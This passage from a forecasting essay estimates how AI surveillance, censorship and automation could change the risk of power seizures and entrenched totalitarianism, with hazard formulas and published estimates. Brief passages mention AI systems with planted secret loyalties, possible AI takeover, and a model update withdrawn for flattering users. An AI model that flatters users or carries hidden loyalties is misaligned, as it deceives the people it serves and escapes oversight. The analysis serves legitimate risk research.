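In September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a user of the messaging service WeChat who sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The message disappeared from his phone and never reached the colleague. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, explains that the big Chinese platforms now scan text, pictures and video with AI, but that human reviewers still judge the ambiguous cases.

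Newer systems use language models, which can detect meanings that a list of banned words would miss. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of about 133,000 examples for a model that flags politically sensitive writing, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. The month before, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for a tool that, its users claimed, reported on protests in the West to Chinese security services. Neither case shows how well such tools work or how many officials use them.

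Language models could matter more in policing than in censorship, because detectives have to sort through false alarms. In a hypothetical country of 10 million adults, 1,000 people are organising against the regime. A surveillance system that flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else would produce about 101,000 names, only 900 of them organisers. If an officer needs a day to check each name, checking them all would take 460 officers about a year. A language model that read each file and dismissed 95% of the false alarms, without dismissing any organisers, would cut the list to about 5,900 names, which 27 officers could check in the same time. The state would also harass far fewer loyal people, who might otherwise turn against it.

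Law says it is unclear whether AI has reduced the cost of China's internal security. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on it in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion.

### Models trained on frightened people

The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that concentrating information handicapped twentieth-century dictatorships but could become their decisive advantage once machines could process it. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) replied in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI can undermine autocracies by reinforcing their rulers' false beliefs. Officials whose careers depend on statistics falsify them, and a model trained on false figures repeats the errors. Where few people may criticise the government openly, few will correct the errors, and decisions based on them can produce more bad data. If a biased system sends more police to one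 district, for example, they will make more arrests there, which will make the district look even more dangerous.

Farrell calls the claims in that essay plausible rather than proven, and says that the political scientist Eddie Yang found evidence for a similar one. Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a Chinese social media company's censorship model. Yang's abstract, which appears in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that AI censorship becomes less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increase. People who have learned to censor themselves rarely write the things a model must be trained on to recognise them. Adding more posts of the same kind hardly improved accuracy.

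Chinese-language posts from Twitter significantly improved the models because people there wrote more freely. Yang's *The Authoritarian Data Problem* extends this point to data from democracies in general, arguing that they are valuable for the AI that autocracies use for repression. Law is more skeptical, because people on Weibo use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear abroad, and he says that simulations have found foreign data too weak to make up for the bias. Both accounts can be right if foreign data improve the models but leave them worse than they would be in a country without censorship.

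Yang's result is probably less discouraging for a dictator now than when he published it. A large language model learns from text from all over the world, including much uncensored Chinese, before anybody adapts it to censorship. It can therefore recognise criticism that no one on Weibo dares to write. New coded phrases will still get past it for a while, and some protests use no words, like the blank sheets of paper that demonstrators held up against China's Covid rules in 2022. Even better models can't detect criticism that people never write or say.

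### Would an AI adviser tell a ruler the truth?

A ruler might learn things from an AI adviser that frightened ministers would not tell him, since the AI has no career or family to protect. He could also ask several copies the same question and compare the answers. Al Majalla's *Can technology save a world hurtling toward disorder?* describes a war game about a US-China crisis in which a team guided by GPT-4 gave more prudent advice than a human team. But this was a single game, and the model was not advising a dictator who disliked bad news.

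Training can make a model flatter its users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too eager to agree with users. A ruler who rewarded pleasing answers would push his own model the same way, probably without noticing. Censorship distorts models too. *Inside the Black Box* (2026) summarises a study by Stanford and Princeton researchers who put 145 politically sensitive questions to four Chinese and five American models. The model from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave inaccurate answers 22% of the time, compared with at most 10% for the American models. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), DeepSeek repeats official narratives on some topics.

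A ruler could keep an uncensored model for himself, as some governments keep secret polls. The model would still depend on reports from officials who had reasons to lie, but it could check some of those reports against other evidence. In 2007, according to a leaked American cable, Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, said he judged his province's economy by its electricity use, rail freight and bank loans because the official output figures were unreliable. AI could extend this method to every factory and field, using satellite images and sensors. The method would be much less useful for measuring loyalty, which leaves fewer physical traces.

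A dictator would also have to heed the information that AI gave him. In 1964, Nikita Khrushchev received a warning through his son about the plot against him, but went on holiday anyway. In an essay for The New York Times (2026), the historian Ruth Ben-Ghiat describes leaders who surround themselves with loyalists, begin to believe their own propaganda and adopt policies that nobody has examined. Such a leader could ignore or replace an accurate AI system, as he could a human adviser.

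### Fewer plots, and perhaps more disasters

Surveillance should lower the hazard of removal by the public, and probably by insiders too. Conspirators have to talk to each other, and a state can watch a few hundred officers and ministers far more closely than millions of citizens. 80,000 Hours adds that better lie detection could help a regime avoid hiring, or remove, people who don't believe in its ideology. There is no study of AI and palace plots comparable to the one on unrest, so any figure for the effect on removal by insiders is a guess.

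Policy disasters and lost wars are the hazards that might rise. In July 1974, the Greek military regime backed a coup in Cyprus. Turkey invaded the island five days later, and the regime handed power to civilians within the week. Argentina's military rulers misjudged Britain's response when they seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, and their regime ended the following year. A ruler may make more mistakes of this kind if AI makes him overconfident, or fewer if he uses it to check his officials' figures.

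A regime can also survive terrible mistakes. Chinese officials claimed a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, and the government later put the true figure at 200 million. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed, but the Communist Party stayed in power. A ruler who can identify his opponents early is more likely to survive his own mistakes, so surveillance could make disasters more frequent but less dangerous to him.

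Suppose surveillance cuts the illustrative regime's public hazard by a quarter and its insider hazard by a fifth (the second figure is invented). The total hazard falls from 5% to about 4.1% a year, and the regime's chance of lasting a century rises from 0.7% to about 1.7%. To cancel this gain, the errors would have to raise the hazard from other causes, including foreign defeat, from 0.7% to about 1.6% a year. An increase that large seems unlikely for most countries but possible for a ruler inclined to start wars.

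### Counting the same effect twice

If a forecaster has already lowered a hazard because machines replace police, whether to lower it again because machines watch people depends on what the first adjustment included. USIP's *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021) separates two effects of the same technologies, which make public life easier for the state to monitor and give protesters fewer chances to win over the regime's supporters. The first effect belongs to the information problem and the second to the dependence mechanism, but a count of protests reflects both.

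The Chinese evidence does not fully separate the effect of better information from the effect of replacing officers. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that a larger share of the recruits worked at desks, so the same contracts improved information and replaced officers. When they allowed for earlier police hiring, the estimated effect of AI on unrest hardly changed, which suggests that most of that effect comes from information. Xu found that security spending was higher after surveillance arrived, which suggests that early systems gave human police more to do. But he also expects surveillance to make dictators rely less on soldiers, and so to reduce the risk of a military takeover.

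To avoid double counting, the forecaster estimates the effect of each change without the other. For information alone, he estimates how the hazard would change if AI surveillance reported to an all-human police force. For dependence alone, he estimates how it would change if obedient machines replaced the police but had only the information the police have now. The table gives invented values for the yearly hazard of removal by the public.

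| | Human police | Obedient machine police |
|---|---|---|
| Today's information | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| AI surveillance | 0.75% | 0.45% |

In this example the dependence multiplier is 0.6 and the information multiplier is 0.75, so the two changes together give a hazard of 0.45%. A forecaster who pictures a robot police force, with its cameras and face recognition, may estimate its multiplier as 0.45, which already includes surveillance. Then multiplying by 0.75 for surveillance counts it twice and gives a hazard of 0.34%, a quarter too low. In a real state the two changes may also reinforce each other, as the Leipzig march suggests, so their joint multiplier could be lower than the product of the two.

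80,000 Hours quotes AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe's list of technologies that could make totalitarianism robust. The list includes lie detection, ubiquitous sensors and autonomous weapons. A single probability based on the whole list already covers both surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it needs no further adjustment for surveillance.

The previous section's estimate of 0.65 for shared control accounts only for officers losing their troops, so a forecaster can apply an information multiplier to it. The estimate of 0.3 for a sole ruler depends on his death, which surveillance would not prevent.

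Some benefits of AI belong to both channels, better information and the replacement of people, and the forecaster has to count each benefit under only one. In 1964, the head of the KGB could have protected Khrushchev by reporting the plot against him, but he had joined it. An AI system reporting directly to Khrushchev would have made him better informed and dependent on one person fewer. The forecaster can reasonably treat this as a gain in information, as long as the KGB chief is not also counted among the people machines have replaced.

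## From annual hazards to a probability for a short transition

A forecaster usually wants to know the chance that somebody seizes power during the *transition window*, the period when AI is changing who can seize power and before new safeguards or a new ruler settle this. The annual hazards don't give this probability directly, because AI would change them during the window.

### Adding up a hazard that changes

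Divide the window into short steps, such as days. If the hazard at time t is h(t) a year and a step lasts Δt years, the chance of getting through that step without a seizure is about 1 − h(t)Δt. The chance of getting through the whole window is the product of these terms. For small x, 1 − x is almost exactly e^(−x), so the product is close to e raised to minus the sum of every h(t)Δt. As the steps shrink, the sum becomes an integral, and the probability of at least one seizure in a window of T years is

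P = 1 − exp(−∫h(t)dt), with the integral running from 0 to T

The integral is the accumulated hazard. Two years at 1% and one year at 4%, in any order, give an accumulated hazard of 0.06 and a probability of 5.8%.

AI enters through h(t):

h(t) = h₀[1 + (m − 1)s(t)]

Here h₀ is the historical hazard, m is the hazard multiplier once AI has removed all need for other people, and s(t) is the substitution share at time t. The hazard rises from h₀ when s is 0 to m times h₀ when s is 1. With m = 10 and s = 0.3, it is 3.7 times h₀. The relevant s is the share for seizing power, which could approach 1 well before machines can run a country.

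Substituting the second formula into the first gives an accumulated hazard of h₀T[1 + (m − 1)s̄], where s̄ is the average of s over the window. The accumulated hazard depends on the path of s only through this average, so a forecaster who can't say when machines will take over each function needs only a guess at s̄.

Nobody has measured m for seizures of power. The historical cases of rulers who needed fewer people mostly concern how long regimes last, so the value of 10 used below is only an illustration.

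### Estimating a rate from an empty record

Suppose 30 wealthy democracies have each gone 50 years without a seizure. That is 1,500 country-years with no events. Dividing zero by 1,500 gives a hazard of zero, and multiplying that by any factor still gives zero.

A record of 1,500 country-years with no events can't establish that the hazard is zero. If the true hazard were 0.2% a year, the chance of such a record would be e^(−3), or about 5%. Any hazard well below 0.2% is compatible with the record, so the estimate depends partly on what the forecaster believed beforehand.

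Bayesian statistics makes that belief explicit as a *prior*, a spread of probability over possible hazards before seeing the data. With k events in n country-years, two common priors give simple averages:

| Prior | Estimated hazard | With k = 0 and n = 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior, which favours low hazards | (k + ½)/n | 0.033% a year |
| Laplace's rule, which treats all hazards as equally likely | (k + 1)/n | 0.067% a year |

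In effect, the Jeffreys prior adds half an imaginary event to the record and Laplace's rule adds a whole one. The choice would hardly matter with 40 real events, but with none it changes the answer by a factor of two.

Laplace's rule also gives different answers depending on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, illustrate this with two seismologists estimating the chance that a region with no earthquake for a decade will have another quiet decade. One treats the past decade as a single trial and gets 2/3, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Sevilla and Erdil remove this dependence by modelling events as a continuous process. After n years without an event, the chance of t more quiet years is then 1/(1 + t/n).

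For five wealthy democracies over ten years, t is 50 country-years and n is 1,500, so the chance of at least one seizure is 3.2%. Ordinary Laplace also gives 3.2%, whether the forecaster counts in years or decades, because the record is 30 times as long as the forecast. The unit would matter a lot for a short record, such as three years of experience with autonomous weapons.

Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula gives too high a probability when there are good reasons to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a LessWrong discussion, similarly argues that Laplace's rule typically overestimates the probability of unprecedented events because it gives them a 50% chance in the first period. A forecaster can do better by basing that first chance on similar cases.

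Europe's rate of successful coups between 1950 and 2010, about 0.2% a year, could supply such a starting point. Giving that rate the weight of 250 country-years makes it equivalent to half an event, and adding the empty record of 1,500 country-years gives 0.5/1,750, or 0.029%. A weight of 1,000 country-years gives 2/2,500, or 0.08%, though the two records overlap, so some years are counted twice. Either weight is defensible, so the range for h₀ is at least as wide as 0.03% to 0.08%, even before considering what counts as a seizure.

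### Five democracies over ten years

Suppose five wealthy democracies are far enough ahead in AI for someone in them to try to seize power. If their risks are independent, their hazards can be added together. With h₀ at 0.033% a year and no effect from AI, the total hazard over ten years is about 0.0167, which gives a 1.7% probability of at least one seizure.

| Window | Average factor on h₀ | P if h₀ = 0.033% | P if h₀ = 0.067% |
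|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years, no effect from AI | 1 | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Ten years, m = 10 throughout | 10 | 15% | 28% |
| Ten years, s rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 5.5 | 8.8% | 17% |
| Ten years, s jumps from 0 to 1 at the end of year eight | 2.8 | 4.6% | 8.9% |
| Three years, m = 10 throughout | 10 | 4.9% | 9.5% |

Applying the full multiplier from the first day gives 15%, nearly twice the figure for a steady rise and more than three times the figure for a late jump. The late jump fits better if dependence on people hardly falls until machines take over the last essential role.

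The late jump looks safer partly because the calculation stops two years after it, when the five countries would face a combined hazard of 1.7% a year. If the window stayed open for another eight years, the probability would reach about 16%.

These figures treat the average hazard as known. If the hazard is uncertain, the forecaster should average the probabilities over its possible values, which lowers the results a little. With the Jeffreys prior, the 15% becomes 13%, a much smaller change than the gap between the last two columns.

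### Self-coups and the empty record

It is plausible that wealthy democracies have had no military coups, but whether they have had no self-coups depends on how the forecaster defines the categories. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, classified the ways in which democracies have ended. By the Polity measure, which goes back to the early 1800s, sitting leaders ended 49% of them, coups 44%, and invasions the rest. By Freedom House ratings, leaders ended 76% of those that failed since 1972 and coups 23%. The leaders' share grew mainly because coups became much rarer.

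Treisman found that, leaving aside foreign occupation, no democracy had failed at an income above about $26,000 per person. The richest to fail was Hungary in 2018, by the measures of Freedom House and the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which collects expert ratings of countries. By the Polity measure, Malaysia failed at $22,000 in 2014. A forecaster who defines "wealthy" as above $30,000 finds no failures partly because that threshold is just above Hungary's income.

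Counting Hungary as one self-coup in the 1,500 country-years raises the Jeffreys estimate from 0.033% to 0.1% a year. The probability of at least one self-coup in five countries over ten years then rises from 1.7% to 4.9% without AI, and from 8.8% to 24% with a steady rise in s and m = 10. One debatable case therefore changes the result about as much as the whole shape of s does. Coders also revise their lists. One version of the Cline Center's coup data added 67 events, 47 of them found by checking another dataset.

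Treisman also estimated the hazard by fitting a statistical model to the survival of democracies, using income, growth, years of democracy, past breakdowns and the politics of neighbouring countries. For the United States in the latest years available, the estimated yearly hazard of breakdown was 0.04% by the Polity measure and 0.07% by V-Dem's. In an earlier article for Good Authority, he put the US hazard for 2016 below 1 in 3,000 (0.033%).

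These results are close to 0.033% and 0.067%, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both methods rely on the fact that rich, old democracies had not failed. Treisman's other measures gave 0.6% (Freedom House) and 0.00002% (an index of electoral democracy), so the highest of the four results is 30,000 times the lowest. He warns readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously. The published version, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023), still calls the probability of an American breakdown extremely low.

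His models' predictions can also be wrong. He fitted a version using only income and state capacity to data up to 1999 and used it to predict the number of breakdowns between 2000 and 2018. It predicted the correct number, 22, by the Polity measure, but only 19 by V-Dem's measure, when there were 40. So a forecaster could have been wrong by a factor of two over two decades even without any effect from AI.

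Events in the United States since then are a harder test. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the country lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years, and the legislature's constraints on the president fell by a third on V-Dem's scale in 2025. Elections remained largely unaffected. Levitsky and Way (2026) go further in *Competitive Authoritarianism in America*, saying that the country has slid, modestly and reversibly, into competitive authoritarianism. AFT's *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy* lists the United States among eroded democracies, along with Turkey and Venezuela.

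Political scientists disagree about how surprising this is. *Why Democracies Survive*, a Journal of Democracy essay on breakdowns between 1920 and 2019, concludes that rich democracies whose wealth comes from industry are still very likely to survive, with a few outliers such as Turkey. *Democracy’s Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026), in the same journal, argues that earlier theories and historically grounded research would have pointed to the risk, including in the United States.

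The American case does not meet the definition of a seizure, since nobody has taken supreme power. It is better to leave the count at zero and raise the hazard for the United States. In Treisman's Polity model, each point lost on the 21-point scale multiplies the hazard by about 1.2, so a fall of two points raises it by about 40%. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance that the case will turn out to be a seizure could instead average the estimates for no event (0.033%) and one event (0.1%). This gives 0.067%, the same as Laplace's rule with an empty record.

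If it turned out to be a seizure, the low estimates would become much less credible. Suppose a forecaster thinks hazards of 0.04% and 0.4% a year are equally likely. A seizure in a given year is ten times as probable under the higher figure, so observing one should raise the forecaster's confidence in that figure from 50% to about 91%.

### A separate rate for autocracies

The democratic rate doesn't apply to China, which is an autocracy and one of the leading AI countries. In the data of Wright and colleagues, dictatorships had a 2.4% chance of falling to a rival autocratic group in an average year. That is roughly 70 times the 0.033% annual rate for wealthy democracies.

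A single average for both kinds of country hides this. In a group of four wealthy democracies and one autocracy that has the average rate, the chance of a seizure somewhere over ten years is 22% without any effect from AI, and the autocracy accounts for 95% of the accumulated hazard. Multiplying every country's hazard by 10 would raise the chance to 92%, but that figure reflects the frequency of coups in dictatorships far more than anything about AI.

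The multipliers should differ too. A dictator already holds supreme power, so the remaining risk is that rivals seize it from him, which obedient machines could make less likely. Suppose m is 10 for the democracies throughout the window and 0.5 for the autocracy. The total probability is 22%, the same as without AI, but the four democracies now account for 53% of the accumulated hazard instead of 5%.

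The 2.4% is an average over very different dictatorships. In LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup?*, which uses four decades of data from 150 countries, military influence in government was the best predictor of coups, more than six times as important as the next factor. A coup in the previous five years was also among the strongest predictors. A one-party state that controls its army and has had no recent coup probably falls well below the average.

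### When the window opens and closes

The window of risk opens when AI first gives someone a realistic chance of seizing power that they would not otherwise have had. It can close when an army adopts machines that refuse unlawful orders, when a legislature prevents any one person from commanding too many of them, or when someone succeeds in seizing power. Safeguards may need a law, a procurement contract and a reliable technical test, in which case they cannot close the window until the last of these is in place.

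In practice, safeguards and plotters would be in a race. If a seizure has a constant hazard λ and safeguards close the window at a constant rate c, the chance that the seizure comes first is

λ/(λ + c)

With the five democracies at m = 10 throughout, λ is 1.7% a year. If safeguards take three years on average, c is one third, and the chance that a seizure comes first is 4.8%. That chance rises to 14% if safeguards take ten years and 33% if they take thirty. Halving the time that safeguards take lowers the risk exactly as much as halving the hazard, and governments can probably do more to shorten the time than to lower the hazard.

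A slow transition is not necessarily more dangerous, however. If ministries and armies adopt AI cautiously, s stays low for most of the window and the extra years add little risk. The danger is greater when an army automates quickly and the legislature takes a decade to regulate it.

Nobody knows when the window will open, so a forecaster has to say whether an estimate assumes that it will. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it opens within the next ten years, equally likely at any moment, and that it then lasts three years with m = 10. Allowing for cases where the ten years end before the window closes, the probability of a seizure by year ten is 5.3% if the window opens and 1.7% if it doesn't, or 3.5% overall. Two forecasters who report 5.3% and 3.5% may therefore hold the same beliefs, with only the first assuming that the window opens.

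### Calendar time or the pace of change

These calculations treat every year alike, which may be wrong if AI compresses a lot of change into a short period. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. In its thought experiment, the century from 1925 runs ten times as fast, so the Second World War lasts about seven months, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

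People would still think, meet and learn at the old speed, though, and many institutions keep rigid schedules. The essay also describes the same century as one in which technology arrives at its historical pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy thought that if the government had had to decide within 24 hours in 1962, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

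Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish two kinds of risk that help here, although their subject is catastrophes that kill everyone or permanently destroy all welfare. A *state risk* applies for as long as the world remains in a given condition, like the risk of an asteroid impact. A *transition risk* comes from the move to a new technology, however long the move takes. A forecaster can include both:

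accumulated hazard = aT + bD

Here a is the hazard per year, T is the length of the window, D is the amount of change and b is the hazard per unit of change. Shortening the window while D stays fixed reduces only the first term.

In the ten-year case with a steady rise in s, the historical background contributes 0.017 to the accumulated hazard and AI contributes 0.075. Suppose the same change happens in three years instead. If AI's contribution depends on how long the transition takes, the total hazard is 0.028 and the probability is 2.7%. If it depends only on the amount of change, the total is 0.08 and the probability is 7.7%.

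Much of what a plotter needs happens at human speed, which favours scaling the risk by calendar time. A president who wants to fill the courts with loyalists has to wait for judges to leave, and better computers don't make officers learn to trust one another faster. But each new system that an army or ministry adopts is an opportunity to give it the wrong loyalties, and ten adoptions offer ten opportunities whether they take three years or ten. Defences would also lag, since a court may need months to rule on something that a plotter's AI planned in an afternoon. Both arguments have some force, and splitting AI's contribution evenly between them gives about 5%.

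Assuming that political events speed up can also lead to double counting. If a decade brought a century of progress and political events sped up to match, ten years would carry the hazard of a hundred. The probability for the five democracies would then be 15% with no multiplier, the same as with m = 10 throughout the decade. A forecaster who set m at 10 because AI speeds everything up, and also counted the decade as a century, would get 81%.

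### Several countries at once

Adding hazards across countries assumes that their outcomes are independent. Regimes have fallen in waves, as in 1848, and democracies have weakened together. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. In Treisman's Polity model, a country's hazard is about 9% lower for each extra point in its neighbours' average score, though he did not find this with every measure of democracy.

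AI would add new links between countries' risks. Five governments might buy from the same supplier, or machines might turn out to help plotters everywhere or nowhere. For the same average m, such links make a seizure somewhere less likely but seizures in several countries more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that m is 91 in all five democracies and a 90% chance that it is 1, so the average is still 10. The chance of at least one seizure over ten years is then 9%, compared with 15% if m is certainly 10, but the chance of seizures in two or more countries is about 4%, compared with 1%.

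One seizure might also cause others by showing that the method works, or prevent them by frightening other governments into adopting safeguards. Neither effect changes the chance of the first seizure.

Clustering also makes the empty record less reassuring. Thirty countries over the same fifty years are not thirty separate tests, because they shared the same mostly calm period. Using V-Dem's measure, Treisman's estimate of the annual risk for the United States reached 1 in 8 in the 1930s. He attributes this to the economic turmoil and to the youth of the democracy, which V-Dem dates only from 1921. If waves like that of the 1930s came once a century on average, a fifty-year record would contain none about 61% of the time.

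### Seizures that nobody can undo

Filan opened his interview with Davidson by asking whether AI could let a small group gain power over a large country and keep it permanently. A small annual hazard means something different over a long period if a seizure can't be undone.

Suppose a democracy has a yearly chance λ of falling to a usurper, and a usurper's regime has a yearly chance μ of giving way to democracy. In the long run, the country spends a share λ/(λ + μ) of its time under usurpers. With λ at 0.33% (ten times the Jeffreys estimate) and μ at 5% (close to the historical breakdown rate), that share is about 6%. If AI cuts μ to 0.7%, the share rises to 32%. If μ is zero, the share is 100%, because the country eventually falls and never recovers.

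If seizures are irreversible, the forecaster therefore has to add up the hazard over the whole future. At 1.7% a year for the five democracies together, the chance that at least one has fallen is 15% after ten years, 57% after fifty and 81% after a century.

A forecaster interested only in lasting seizures should multiply the accumulated hazard by the share that last. A regime under sole control was estimated earlier to have an 18% chance of surviving a century. Applying that figure to the ten-year window, with m = 10 throughout, gives about a 3% chance of a seizure whose regime lasts a century. This is an upper figure for that window, since many plotters would never gain sole control.

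The risk can stay limited even if seizures are irreversible, provided the hazard keeps falling. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, existential risk could peak and then decline, perhaps fast enough to leave a positive chance of surviving indefinitely. The same arithmetic applies to seizures. If the combined hazard of 1.7% a year halved every ten years as safeguards improved, the hazard summed over all future years would be 0.24, and the chance that at least one of the five democracies ever fell would be 21%. If the hazard instead settled at a tenth of its peak, the chance would still approach 100%, though it would take about four centuries to reach 50%.

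## Published estimates and the adjustments they imply

A forecaster can also run these formulas in reverse to find the annual hazard behind a published probability. If an event has a probability P of happening within T years and its hazard is constant, the hazard is −ln(1 − P)/T a year. Dividing this by the historical hazard gives the multiplier that the estimate implies. Both calculations need a precisely defined event and a time period, but some published estimates lack one or the other.

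### An AI-enabled coup in the United States

Davidson's estimate is the easiest to compare with the record of coups. He gave it in *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, a July 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast interview with Gus Docker, which is transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Asked about the risk over the next 30 years, he guessed "10% or something" for the United States. He put the risk from existing political trends, ignoring AI, at around 2%.

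A 10% probability over 30 years corresponds to a hazard of 0.35% a year, and a 2% probability to 0.067% a year. The lower hazard happens to equal the Laplace estimate from 1,500 country-years without a seizure of power, although Davidson was thinking about current American politics.

The ratio of the two hazards is about 5.2, which is the average factor by which AI multiplies the hazard over the 30 years. The full multiplier m must be larger. It is about 9.4 if the substitution share rises steadily from 0 to 1, and about 13.6 if the share stays at 0 for 20 years and then jumps to 1. The illustrative value of 10 used earlier is close to what Davidson's guess implies, but he did not derive his guess from data either.

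The implied factor depends heavily on the baseline.

| Baseline | Hazard per year | Average factor implied by 10% over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Empty record, Jeffreys prior | 0.033% | 10.5 |
| Davidson's own 2% over 30 years | 0.067% | 5.2 |
| Jeffreys prior, counting Hungary as a self-coup | 0.1% | 3.5 |
| Five democracies combined, Jeffreys prior | 0.17% | 2.1 |
| Treisman's highest estimate for the United States | 0.6% | 0.6 |

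The fourth row compares one country's risk with the baseline for five, so its factor is misleadingly low. If each of the five democracies had a hazard of 0.35%, the chance of at least one seizure would be 16% over ten years and 41% over thirty. But Davidson's reasons don't transfer easily to the other four, because he pointed to American politicians' lack of interest in regulating AI companies and to a president who is using sophisticated legal strategies to increase his own power.

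Treisman's highest estimate implies a 16% chance of breakdown over 30 years even without AI. With that baseline, Davidson's estimate would mean that AI makes American democracy safer. Davidson plainly doesn't believe that, so his baseline must be lower.

Davidson's 10% also allows for the possibility that AI won't become powerful enough in time. If he gave that possibility a 50% chance and thought the risk would then stay at 2%, the risk if powerful AI does arrive would have to be 18% for his overall estimate to be 10%. The average factor would then be nearly 10 instead of 5. It is unclear from his interview which split he had in mind.

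Docker also asked about the next five years, but Davidson gave no number. He said he would see no risk over so short a period without the prospect of AI automating its own research. In the scenario he described, that happens in three years, a few people control superintelligent AI a year later, and a seizure of power follows a year after that. A 10% risk over 30 years is compatible with a five-year risk of 1.7%, if the hazard is a constant 0.35% a year, or 0.3%, if AI adds nothing until the end of year five.

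Davidson gave Filan the same 10% for the United States but called it "very made up" and did not state a period. He said it was similar to his probability that AI itself takes over. He thought some of the conditions were fairly likely, such as a very small number of companies developing superintelligent AI. He thought it less likely that somebody would take an egregious step, such as planting a secret loyalty, and that the plan would then work. He suggested two steps of 40% each, which multiply to 16%. The fairly likely conditions would need a joint chance of about 63% to bring this down to 10%.

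He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a company's leaders and the executive branch offer separate routes to a coup. Two independent routes at 10% each would give 19%, and two at 16% would give 29%. His reasoning therefore supports estimates from about 10% to 30%, and he chose the low end.

### A world government that lasts a thousand years

In his chapter "The totalitarian threat", which he quoted in a 2008 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan gives a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. Spread evenly over the next thousand years, that is a hazard of 0.0051% a year, or about 1 in 19,500.

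Caplan used history to identify what ends totalitarian regimes, but did not calculate a rate from it. Summarising the chapter for Econlib (2005), he noted that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. Caplan asked whether this short duration was inherent. According to 80,000 Hours, his answer was that where foreign armies did not defeat these regimes, a dictator's successors relaxed their control, partly because they had learned how much better freer countries were doing. A single world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer country to compare itself with.

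This explains why Caplan's conditional estimates vary so much. He puts the probability at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and at 25% if it falls to one. Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality traits changes his estimate less, to 3% if parents remain free to choose and 10% if governments regulate it extensively. His overall estimate of 5% implies that he gives a single world government a chance of at most about 20%, since 20% × 25% already makes 5%.

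A simple historical rate would give a regime far less than a 25% chance of lasting a thousand years. Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union, the Khmer Rouge and North Korea together account for about 168 regime-years and three endings, a hazard of about 1.8% a year. At that rate, the chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 57 million. A 25% chance requires a hazard of at most 0.14% a year, about a thirteenth of the rate for these four regimes and a thirty-sixth of the 5% used earlier for autocracies in general. Even the most durable regime considered earlier, which no longer faced removal by the public, by insiders or by a foreign army, had about a 69% chance of lasting a century, and so about a 2% chance of lasting a thousand years.

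Caplan's 25% is still defensible, because a one-in-four chance that a world government would face practically no hazard gives the same result as a moderately low hazard. The breakdown rates of ordinary dictatorships provide little evidence about whether such a government could ever remove every cause of collapse.

Caplan's 5% probably already includes some of what AI might contribute, because he allowed for technologies that would help a totalitarian government last, including better surveillance, ways to engineer behaviour and longer lives for leaders. A forecaster should therefore hesitate before multiplying the 5% by a factor for AI, even though Caplan wrote before modern AI.

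### Clare's chain and its revision

80,000 Hours published Stephen Clare's article on stable totalitarianism in August 2024 and announced it to subscribers in *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024). The article's calculation originally gave about 1 in 30,000. 80,000 Hours soon updated the article in response to feedback, and the calculation now gives about 1 in 330.

| Step | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
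| Technology | 10%: an AI system gives whoever controls it a decisive edge | 25%: future technologies make entrenchment possible |
| Actor | 3%: a totalitarian state invents it first, or the first state to invent it becomes totalitarian | 25%: a leader or group tries to entrench their rule |
| Success | 1%: the state entrenches its rule perpetually | 5%: they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and entrench their rule |
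| Product | 0.003% | 0.3% |

The 5% chance of success comes from the revised version and the 1 in 30,000 figure from the original, so quoting them together mixes the two versions. The original covered any future invention "at some point", while the revision covers roughly the next century.

The overall estimate rose about a hundredfold. The chance for technology increased by a factor of 2.5, for success by a factor of five and for the actor by a factor of more than eight. Much of the last increase comes from a broader definition of the event. Critics had asked whether an AI-powered totalitarian state might begin as a democracy or a company, and the revised version counts any leader or group that tries to create one.

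80,000 Hours gives several reasons for putting the chance of success at only 5%. A would-be eternal dictator would have to solve technical problems, overcome fierce resistance and head off countless social and technical changes. No totalitarian state has come close to dominating the world. The article also says the figure is low partly because people would make a big effort to stop such an outcome, so the risk would be higher if they saw the low figure and relaxed.

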